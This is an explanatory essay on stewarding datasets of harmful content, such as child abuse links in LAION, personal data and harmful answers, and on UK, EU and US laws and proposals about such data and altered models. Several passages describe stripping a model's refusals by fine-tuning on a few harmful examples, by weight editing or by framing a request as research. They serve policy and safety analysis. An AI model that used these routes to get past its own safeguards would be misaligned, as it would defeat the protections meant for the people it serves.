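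The percentage of child abuse images in a dataset is a poor measure of their harm, because surrounding them with harmless material doesn't reduce it. Each image records the abuse of a particular child, and each further copy wrongs that person again. Some images also appeared more than once in the dataset, which Thiel considers especially worrying because a model may learn the likeness of a specific victim.

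The effect on models is less clear. The same report says the images probably had some influence, but not necessarily a large one, since a model can combine what it learned about sex with what it learned about children. The strongest reasons for removing abuse images are therefore the victims and the law, which would still apply if a model trained on the cleaned index produced the same pictures.

LAION stresses, correctly, that it has never distributed images, only links and descriptions. This distinction matters less than it might seem, because people use the index by downloading the images. On the software platform GitHub, the policy *Child Sexual Exploitation or Abuse* forbids linking to such material as well as uploading it.

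A steward who comes across a suspected abuse image should stop, avoid making copies and contact an authorised body. Reviewing the collection by hand to see how bad it is would add to the harm and could be a crime.

### Personal data

Lawful pictures and text can still expose people. During LAION's revision, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every match. Removing unconfirmed cases barely affects a dataset of billions, but it might take away much of the value of a corpus of a few thousand conversations.

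*TEDI* (2025), a set of questions for judging a dataset's documentation, covers how the makers identified privacy-sensitive content, whether they verified it and how uncertain their estimate is. The uncertainty matters because programs that remove names and telephone numbers miss some, and they can't remove a story whose details identify the person who told it.

Removing too many personal details can spoil a moderation dataset. A filter meant to stop people from publishing an ex-partner's address needs examples of messages that contain addresses. Invented addresses would work just as well, so replacing details is often better than deleting them. The replacement hasn't worked if searching for a sentence from the corpus leads to the account of the person who wrote it.

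### Prompts alone, or answers too

Testing whether a model refuses harmful prompts requires only the prompts, but training a filter to check a model's output requires examples of harmful answers.

Training on a handful of harmful answers can undo a model's refusals, so cutting their number from 10,000 to 1,000 would do little to protect models. The steward should focus on what the answers contain and be most cautious with accurate accounts of rare technical processes, which people may not find elsewhere. In these entries, the steward can keep the prompt and label and replace the answer with a neutral one-line summary.

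To find out whether the answers are necessary, the steward can train one filter with them and one without, then test both on fresh examples. If the two filters perform equally well, the answers add risk for no benefit. If the steward leaves out answers that users need, the mistake shows up after release, when users start generating them with altered models. The harmful text then exists anyway, in several versions that nobody has audited.

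### Open, gated or closed

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. An outsider was able to find the harmful links in LAION's own index because it was public, which gives the argument some support. Nobody outside a company can inspect its private training data in the same way. But the outsider found the links more than a year after LAION had assembled the index, and by then people had downloaded it and trained models on it.

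Gated access still lets some people inspect the corpus, and it discourages casual misuse. It also excludes legitimate users, especially those who have no university email address or are unwilling to wait for approval. Gating achieves little if nobody reads the applications or if the same data is available elsewhere without restriction.

A steward can also keep the corpus private and let others benefit from it, for example by running outsiders' filters on it and returning the scores. This suits accurate technical material, such as the biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues withheld. But outsiders have to trust the scores, and the arrangement ends when the steward loses interest or funding.

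### What licences, gates and platform rules can enforce

These measures do different things, and stewards often expect too much of them.

| Measure | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Give the owner grounds to act against a known breach | Prevent a download |
| Warning tag | Keep people from coming across explicit material by accident | Check who they are |
| Gate with automatic approval | Record contact details and agreement to terms | Turn away a dishonest applicant |
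| Gate with manual approval | Turn away unsuitable applicants | Recover copies from approved ones |
| Platform rules | Remove a dataset or an account | Reach copies elsewhere |

Licences tend to become less effective as data is passed on. MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of faces from Microsoft, came with a licence for non-commercial research only. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on it, and only three carried the same restriction. They also read online discussions about using models trained on non-commercial data, in which one commenter said that nearly everyone assumes the restriction doesn't extend to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers call this evidence anecdotal. A steward who wants a licence to cover trained models should at least say so in it. Few of the datasets in the study had licences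 that did this.

LAION strongly advises against using Re-LAION-5B in industry, but it published the dataset under the Apache licence. That licence permits commercial use, so a company can ignore the advice without breaching the licence terms.

On Hugging Face, a steward can require users to share their contact details and accept terms before downloading a dataset. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* says that the site approves these requests automatically unless the steward turns on manual review. With automatic approval, someone who intends to misuse the data can get it just by completing the form. The steward can revoke a user's access at any time, according to Hugging Face, but this doesn't delete copies the user has already downloaded.

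The list of users may be the most useful part of a gate, because it lets the steward write to everyone who has the data if a problem appears later. LAION had to post a notice on its website and hope that people would see it. It later put both versions of Re-LAION-5B behind a gate and asked users for their affiliation.

The platform also has its own rules. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, shows that the policy in force in October 2026 dated from April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces the central clause, which restricts any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent or used for harassment, terrorist content, content that glorifies violence, and other people's private information. Another clause, which ConductAtlas labels as one for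 Australian users, requires uploaders to take steps to minimise the risk that their content could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

Most of these restrictions depend on consent or on the attitude expressed in the text, so erotic fiction about adults or a report of a murder wouldn't obviously break them. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value. Moderation datasets are harder to place because the clause also restricts "content involving harassment", which, read literally, would cover labelled threats collected to train a filter. The company can decide such cases individually, though ConductAtlas notes that the policy doesn't define the criteria. A steward with an unusual dataset would do well to ask the company before uploading it.

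Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts, but it doesn't always do so when content appears to break the rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in July 2025 journalists sent the company a list of models for making sexual images of real people without consent, and it removed only some of them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a similar outcome in November 2026, when the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. Both cases concern models, but the same policy covers datasets, and a platform that relies mostly on reports will be slow to act on content its users like.

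Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This works well for a dispute about wrong labels, but a public report of an illegal image could draw attention to it, so the person reporting it should use the company's private safety contact and a child-protection hotline instead. Thiel's report called on Hugging Face to provide better ways to report and remove links to abusive material. According to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, the company replied that it regularly worked with regulators and child safety groups to do this.

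### Documenting the choice

The usual model for documentation is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists its contents as the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, recommended uses, distribution and maintenance. *Data Cards* (2022), a similar template, adds fields for unsuitable uses and for any training people need before they get access. The template covers only *known* uses, suitable or unsuitable, since nobody could list them all.

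The steward of a harmful corpus should also record which options they rejected and why, so that a later steward can tell whether the reasons still hold. For example, if the makers chose open release because five similar corpora were public, the later steward should reconsider that choice once four of them are no longer available.

Detailed documentation can also help people misuse a corpus. A list that ranks entries by severity would make it easier to build a filter, but also easier to extract the worst material. The steward can publish the proportion of each kind of harm, with its margin of error, and give the detailed labels only to approved users.

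Figures that don't add up in a dataset announcement are a warning sign. LAION puts its original index at 5.8 billion links and the new one at 5.53 billion, a difference of more than 200 million even allowing for rounding. But it reports removing only 65 million links for one version and 176 million for the other. There may be an innocent explanation, such as duplicates, but readers can't tell from the announcement.

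Documentation should also remain available after a dataset is withdrawn. The MS-Celeb-1M licence disappeared from public view along with the dataset's website, so people who still had the data could no longer look up the terms.

### Planning for withdrawal

Deprecation means telling people to stop using a dataset, or a version of it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which covers datasets for testing models, describes options ranging from updating the faulty parts to abandoning the whole dataset. The *Critical Field Guide* recommends a framework in which the steward gives the reasons, a timeline, a way to appeal and rules for any later access. Anyone writing a new paper would also have to confirm that they hadn't used the withdrawn version.

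Datasets withdrawn without such a plan can remain in use, as Peng and colleagues found. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and of DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance-style videos of people, withdrew them in April 2019. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, the researchers still found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020, counting derivatives. If the sample is representative, the totals were about 270 and 365.

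Withdrawn datasets stayed in use partly because copies remained available, but poor communication probably contributed too. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which doesn't suggest anything was wrong. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels, and its website showed only an error message.

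A host can prevent some of the confusion over revised and withdrawn datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that repositories give every revision a version number, name a responsible contact and keep a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset explaining why it was withdrawn. If a dataset's makers have lost interest, *Deprecating Benchmarks* would let government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups issue the deprecation notice. Because these groups have their own motives, the paper says they should explain their decisions more fully.

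Deleting a withdrawn dataset completely isn't always best, because researchers may need it to find out why a system trained on it behaves as it does. A restricted archive can give them access if the dataset was withdrawn over privacy or bad labels, but not if it contains material that ordinary researchers cannot lawfully hold.

Models are even harder to withdraw than data, because deleting a training picture doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection sampled 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 13 used the dataset and 29 relied on the classifier or model. Stanford had called an early version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for explicit images, and it remained on Hugging Face for eight months after LAION-5B was withdrawn. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source,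 researchers say* reports that Runway removed it the day before Re-LAION-5B appeared and described the removal as a planned retirement of old models. Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said that the next step was to withdraw the other "tainted models".

A steward should keep a list of the corpus's users, its known derivatives and the known models trained on it. If new papers still use the old version a year after its withdrawal, researchers either haven't seen the withdrawal notice or weren't convinced by it.

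### One dataset and two stewards

Suppose Nadia and Tom are jointly responsible for a moderation dataset at a university (all details and figures here are invented). Their team ran a free chatbot and collected 20,000 conversations, which the users agreed to have published. They want to help small companies train filters that catch threats, sexual abuse and drug dealing without blocking harm-reduction advice.

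Their annotators label every conversation. Eight sexualise someone who may be a child, so the team reports them to an authorised body and removes them from the corpus. It also replaces all the names, addresses and telephone numbers it can find. Of the remaining conversations, 1,200 contain harmful answers. A chemist reviews the 150 that explain how to make drugs and thinks some of the instructions might work, so Nadia and Tom agree to replace those 150 answers with summaries. They keep the other 1,050 because a test filter trained without them performs much worse.

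They also fine-tune one copy of a small model on the corpus and another on a comparable public corpus, and both copies stop refusing most of the requests they previously refused. The new corpus therefore seems to add little to what people can already do to a model.

Nadia favours open release. She expects 200 groups to use the data, of which 60 would give up if they had to apply. She guesses that 50 people would misuse the harmful answers. Manual review of applications would stop 30 of them, but she thinks 27 of those would find a substitute. On these estimates, requiring applications would prevent three cases of misuse and stop 60 groups from building their filters.

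Tom accepts these figures but objects that they cover only the damage to models. Someone who wants to embarrass or blackmail the chatbot's users could not use another dataset instead, because no other corpus contains their conversations. Tom would review every application, since he can still open the dataset in a year if nothing goes wrong, but Nadia could not reverse an open release.

They ask a colleague to try to identify the users in 200 random conversations, and she identifies nobody. Nadia is reassured. Tom points out that when a test of 200 finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence:

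$$\frac{3}{200}=1.5\%,\qquad 20{,}000\times 1.5\% = 300$$

Up to 300 conversations might therefore be traceable to a person. Nadia thinks the real number is probably far lower, and that the users knew their words would be public. Tom doubts that a student who asked about drugs late at night had thought much about that.

Both positions are reasonable, and a larger identification test would do more than further argument to bring Nadia and Tom closer to agreement. Facts about how the conversations were collected could also settle the disagreement. If the users had agreed only to research by approved institutions, Nadia would have to accept gated access. If paid annotators had invented all the conversations, Tom's main objection would no longer apply, and losing the 60 groups would be hard to justify.

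## What laws and policy proposals would restrict

The law would probably allow both of the options Nadia and Tom argued about, open and gated release, for a corpus like theirs, but it would allow neither for a collection of child abuse images. A rule may regulate the data, the training, the altered model, the platform or the output, and that determines whether it applies to a given corpus. Most new AI rules regulate models and what people make with them. The rules that can make a dataset itself illegal are mostly older and don't mention AI.

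| What the rule regulates | Rule | Who must comply | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | UK and US offences of possessing or distributing child abuse images | Anyone | Yes |
| Data | UK offence of possessing information useful to terrorists | Anyone without a reasonable excuse | Yes |
| Training | EU duty to publish a summary of training data | Developers of general-purpose models | Yes |
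| Model | EU bans on systems that make child abuse images, or intimate images without consent | Providers and professional users | Yes, from 2 December |
| Model | UK offence of making, possessing or supplying a child abuse image generator | Anyone | Not in force in late August; ministers choose the date |
| Platform | UK and US duties to report child abuse material | Certain online services | Yes |
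| Output | UK offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Users | Yes |

### Data that is illegal to hold

In Britain it is a crime to create, possess or distribute child abuse images, including AI-generated ones, as the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms. People accused of possession can try to prove they had a legitimate reason, but judges have said courts may be sceptical of claims of research. US federal law bans knowingly possessing or distributing such images and has no general exemption for researchers. It also covers computer-generated pictures that a viewer couldn't tell from photographs of a real child. But prosecutors may have trouble with wholly synthetic pictures, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on images that involved no real child.

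The US offence requires knowledge, so a developer who unwittingly downloaded abuse images through LAION-5B did not commit it. That changes once someone tells the developer what the files contain. Federal law gives a defence to people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. A developer who had downloaded 1% of LAION-5B would have had about 22 such images, too many for this defence. Stewards therefore have a strong legal reason to get a collection checked against hash lists before anyone else downloads it.

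Text can be illegal too. Since 2015 it has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends this to advice on creating abuse images and adds a similar offence in Scotland, though neither change was in force in late August 2026. In 2023, according to the factsheet, offenders on dark web forums widely shared a guide to making such images with a mainstream AI model. Anyone who archives those forums could easily copy it. The Scottish offence includes a defence for people who hadn't read the item and had no reason to suspect what it contained. Archivists who never look at their data would still struggle to use this defence if they had copied a forum used by offenders, because it would be hard to claim that they suspected nothing.

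Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and academic research or journalism can count as one. A university that keeps a bomb-making manual to test a filter may therefore have a defence that a hobbyist with the same manual lacks.

Personal data is a more common problem. Conversation logs often mention people's health or sex lives, which EU data protection law specially protects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lets developers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But they must not pass the data to anyone else and must delete it afterwards, so a steward can't use this exception to justify publishing a corpus. Digital rights groups think the exception is too generous. In EDRi's *The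 AI Omnibus* (2026), they argue that replacing names with codes gives too little protection, because advanced AI tools can easily work out who the people are.

### Duties on people who train models

The AI Act doesn't forbid training a model on harmful text, but it requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and a general description of the others. A developer would have to name a huge web corpus but could leave a collection of 30,000 abusive conversations unnamed, even if the smaller collection had more effect on the model's refusals. The summaries will still help stewards who withdraw a large corpus and want to know which models were trained on it.

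These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. The Commission can demand information, require changes to a model and impose fines.

Most people who fine-tune a model on harmful data have no such duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses at least about a third of the computing that went into the original model. Training on 100 harmful examples, which was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023, uses a tiny fraction of that.

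The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models addresses harmful fine-tuning more directly. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, promise safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks. The code also suggests filtering the training data. But the chapter focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it has little bearing on abusive or sexual text. The code is voluntary, and signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act, although developers may rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

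The AI Act sets quality criteria for datasets only when developers use them to build high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The July regulation postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The requirements will apply to whoever builds the system, so someone who publishes a corpus of violent text won't have to meet them.

### Models made to produce abuse images

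The EU's two new bans cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. Providers may not put such systems on the market, and professional users may not use a system to make this material. The bans begin on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

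A provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks them if the system's design, training or features make such material a foreseeable and repeatable result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Neither ban applies to datasets, because a dataset is not an AI system. Training data still matters indirectly, because training can help make abuse foreseeable and the regulation's preamble lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard. A company that trained an image generator on an unfiltered mixture of pornography and children's pictures would find it harder to defend its precautions. Companies might therefore ask the makers of image datasets for evidence of an audit. The bans hardly affect text datasets, because the ban on intimate material covers images, video, audio and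 similar material, and the EU's definition of child abuse material is essentially visual.

Suppose a company releases an open-weight image generator trained on filtered pictures, and Max fine-tunes it on a public collection of nudes. If he sells the result as a tool for undressing people in photographs, he breaks the AI Act's ban. The maker of the collection doesn't break it, though other laws may apply to the maker. The company's legal position depends partly on whether Max made a "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. A week of training probably qualifies, but a change that a free program makes in a few minutes might not.

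If Max gives his version away as a hobby, the ban may not apply to him. The AI Act treats a system as placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, though this can include supplying it for free. The Act also imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Prosecutors would then have to rely on national criminal law.

Britain has created a criminal offence that also covers private individuals. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a "thing" made or adapted for creating child abuse images, or facilitating their creation, faces up to five years in prison. According to the factsheet on the Act, the images were already illegal, but the models that offenders had fine-tuned to produce them were not. It describes a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named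 victims. Section 99 of the Act deals separately with people who make or supply generators of fake intimate images.

The offence concerning child abuse image generators might also apply to some datasets, because the Act defines a "thing" to include "information in electronic form". For example, someone might collect ordinary photographs of one girl and caption them to train a model that makes abuse images of her. The collection would seem to fit the definition even though each photograph is lawful. A moderation dataset or a broad corpus of adult material would not, because nobody made or adapted it for that use. The factsheet covers only models, so the courts may have to decide how far the wording extends.

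This offence may not be in force yet. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law firm DWF's briefing for police forces, only certain parts of the Act took effect on 29 June 2026. The official text still marked the offence as not in force in late August. Ministers choose the starting date under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, so anyone affected should check for a more recent announcement.

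US federal law on child abuse images mainly punishes people for the images themselves, not for having a tool that can make them. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing such images. This test is narrow, because the maker of a model that also draws landscapes could argue that abuse images were not its sole purpose.

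### Permission to test

These offences make it legally difficult to test whether a model can produce abuse images, because a successful test produces one. Britain's new offence has defences for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Act also lets a minister authorise other organisations to possess the generators for purposes such as testing. The EU's ban on child abuse material exempts whatever national law permits, which can include deliberately attacking a model to check that it complies. Testers in the EU therefore have to check their own country's law.

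The American possession offence has no comparable exemption. Researchers without permission can use a harmless stand-in for the abusive images, as Creţu and colleagues did when they tested data filters, although this can't prove how a model would respond to the real request. Authorising a few specialist bodies seems a sensible compromise, provided that they also test models for small developers, which have the least money for safety and would otherwise have the fewest ways to check their work.

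### Duties on platforms and users

Platforms need to act mainly once they know about illegal material. Under Britain's new offence, a host isn't liable for a user's image generator if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it or blocks access after finding out. A specific report from an outsider can therefore end the host's protection. Another offence in the same Act covers people who run or moderate an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, and carries up to ten years in prison. It was not in force in late August either.

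Some reporting duties already apply. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes rules that require certain British user-to-user services to report child sexual abuse content to the National Crime Agency. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material that they know about, but doesn't require them to search for it. If a user finds such images in a hosted dataset, the platform can't treat the discovery as an ordinary dispute about the dataset's quality.

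Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought this offence into force. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These rules apply however the image was made, so offenders can't avoid them by switching to another corpus or method. They also don't restrict research data. But the police may never learn of an image that someone makes at home and keeps private.

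### Lawful adult, violent and drug-related text

Laws against child abuse images can be strict because each real image records a crime against a child, and nobody needs to circulate it to discuss the subject. But people have good reasons to publish most sexual, violent and drug-related text, such as novels, war reporting, erotic fiction about adults and advice on avoiding an overdose.

The EU's lawmakers accepted that their ban on intimate images restricts free expression, but argued that it was proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows material made with consent. A ban on "harmful datasets" would have none of these limits. Enforcing it would require separating promotion of harm from discussion of it across millions of documents, which even expert annotators find difficult.

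American courts give such text particularly strong protection. Legislatures can restrict obscenity, but in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to treat violent entertainment the same way. Whether dangerous instructions are illegal usually depends on the speaker's purpose. Teaching someone to make a bomb, for example, is a federal crime if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. A researcher who publishes labelled threats to train a filter has no such intention. A federal ban on the dataset because someone might misuse it would probably fail in court.

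Britain allows somewhat less. Besides its terrorism offences, it bans some extreme pornography, and the government's documents on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* cover further restrictions on adult pornography. A corpus published lawfully in the United States may therefore contain images that are illegal to download in Britain. A steward who expects users in several countries should check the strictest of the relevant laws or leave out the doubtful images.

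### Banning altered models from public repositories

Tech Against Terrorism has made the most specific proposals about altered models. Its July 2026 press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, rejects a ban on open models and recommends action at the "distribution and evaluation layers". It asks governments to track the circulation of altered models and treat it as a major national security concern. By October, according to CBS News, the organisation was also proposing to ban models without safeguards from public repositories.

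Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face welcomed the October report's benchmark but objected that some of its recommendations were "incompatible with open research" and might make the wider ecosystem less safe. He doesn't specify which ones in the remarks CBS News quotes, but a repository ban is the most likely, since it would directly restrict what researchers can share. He also says that Hugging Face regularly acts against datasets and models that break its content policy.

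His objection has some merit. Tech Against Terrorism downloaded altered models to test them, and a complete ban would make it harder for other researchers to repeat those tests. A platform could reduce this problem by letting approved researchers download the models, but it would still have to decide which models to remove. If it removed those that advertise a lack of safeguards, their makers would choose names that don't mention it. If it tested every model, it would need to set a pass mark, and many unaltered models failed Tech Against Terrorism's October test.

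Removing openly advertised models would probably put off some casual users, but few determined ones. According to CBS News' account of the report, altered versions of popular models appear online less than three days after the originals. WXXI News reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann is preparing to keep his weight-editing tool available even if platforms remove the models made with it.

A government can enforce a ban against a large company within its jurisdiction, but anonymous uploaders can move to a platform elsewhere. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. This helps against a foreign company with European customers, but much less against a pseudonymous uploader with no assets in Europe. EDRi adds that the EU still allows companies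 to export systems that it bans at home. Britain's image-generator offence can apply to British nationals and companies that act abroad, but not to a foreigner who uploads a generator from another country. The police could still prosecute people in Britain who download it.

A repository ban would also leave datasets of harmful content available. Extending the ban to datasets would mainly hurt people who build filters, as withdrawing a dataset does.

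### Independent tests and protection before release

Tech Against Terrorism also wants governments and developers to pay for independent benchmarks. This proposal is easier to defend because such tests are cheap and governments can fund tests of any model they can obtain, wherever its developer is based. In a July pilot, Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models and found weaknesses that an overall refusal rate would not show. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those about improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. When the testers presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

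Developers can use these results to fix specific problems. The organisation has a stake in the proposal because it offers to work with developers on their tests, so a public funder should invite other groups to apply as well. A good benchmark also needs harmful prompts that developers haven't used in training. The funder could keep some prompts private and publish the rest, along with the method.

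The organisation's press release links AI tools to more than 30 public cases of terrorism or mass violence and more than 70 deaths. The figures cover at least 11 tools and don't show that AI caused the deaths. In October the organisation reported almost no evidence that terrorists used the models it had studied, so the cases support testing ordinary models more than removing altered ones.

Another proposal is for developers to make models harder to alter before releasing them. Developers should try, but making this a strict legal requirement now would be a mistake. Tampering defeated the refusals of every model in TamperBench, so a law requiring developers to show that nobody could remove a model's refusals would rule out every open-weight release. That would amount to the ban that Tech Against Terrorism says it doesn't want. The organisation's director, Adam Hadley, comes closer to supporting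 a ban in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, where he questions whether developers should release a model at all if it has dangerous abilities and no robust guardrails.

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights would resist this. They concede that open models carry "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. If attackers can already get a capable open model, prohibiting the next one mainly deprives law-abiding people. The argument is much weaker for a model that would give attackers an ability they don't yet have. It also doesn't support the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, a claim Dario Amodei disputes. Both sides have money at stake, since some signatories profit when people use open models and Amodei's company sells access to closed ones.

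A more workable rule would require developers to tamper with their own models before release, have an outsider repeat some of the tests, and publish what the altered models can do. This would cost a large company little compared with training. It would show whether a release adds a dangerous ability, though it wouldn't keep the model's refusals in place. The EU could demand this of foreign companies that offer models there, but it couldn't stop people from downloading a model whose developer ignores the European market.

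### Tiers of access to dangerous data

Some dataset publishers already separate their data by risk. WildChat's toxic conversations, for example, are available only to people who apply. The EU and UK rules don't require such a division for training data in general. Britain's power to authorise testers comes closest, because it lets named organisations hold material that is illegal for everyone else to hold.

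A law or a funding condition could make such divisions standard. For a drug-related corpus, the steward might publish the prompts and labels, share harmful answers only with identified applicants, and keep accurate synthesis instructions on a secure computer where approved researchers could run tests without taking copies. The instructions are most worth restricting, particularly if developers start to leave the relevant chemistry out of pretraining. Restricting a set of ordinary compliant answers would achieve little, because substitutes are easy to find.

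The burden on researchers would depend on who approves the applications. If each university ran its own scheme, a small company in Kenya might have to persuade ten committees that it was trustworthy. A shared approval that several archives accept would reduce this work, but one bad decision could then give an untrustworthy applicant access to all of them.

Tiers also work only for data that isn't already public. If the instructions come from published papers, someone in another country can collect them again and release them openly, and the first country's courts can do little about it. Research funders may have more influence than legislators because they can make restricted storage a condition of a grant before anyone assembles the collection, even when the team works in several countries. They would need to define the restricted material by what it enables, such as making a particular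 class of drug, because a rule covering everything "drug-related" would also restrict the overdose advice.
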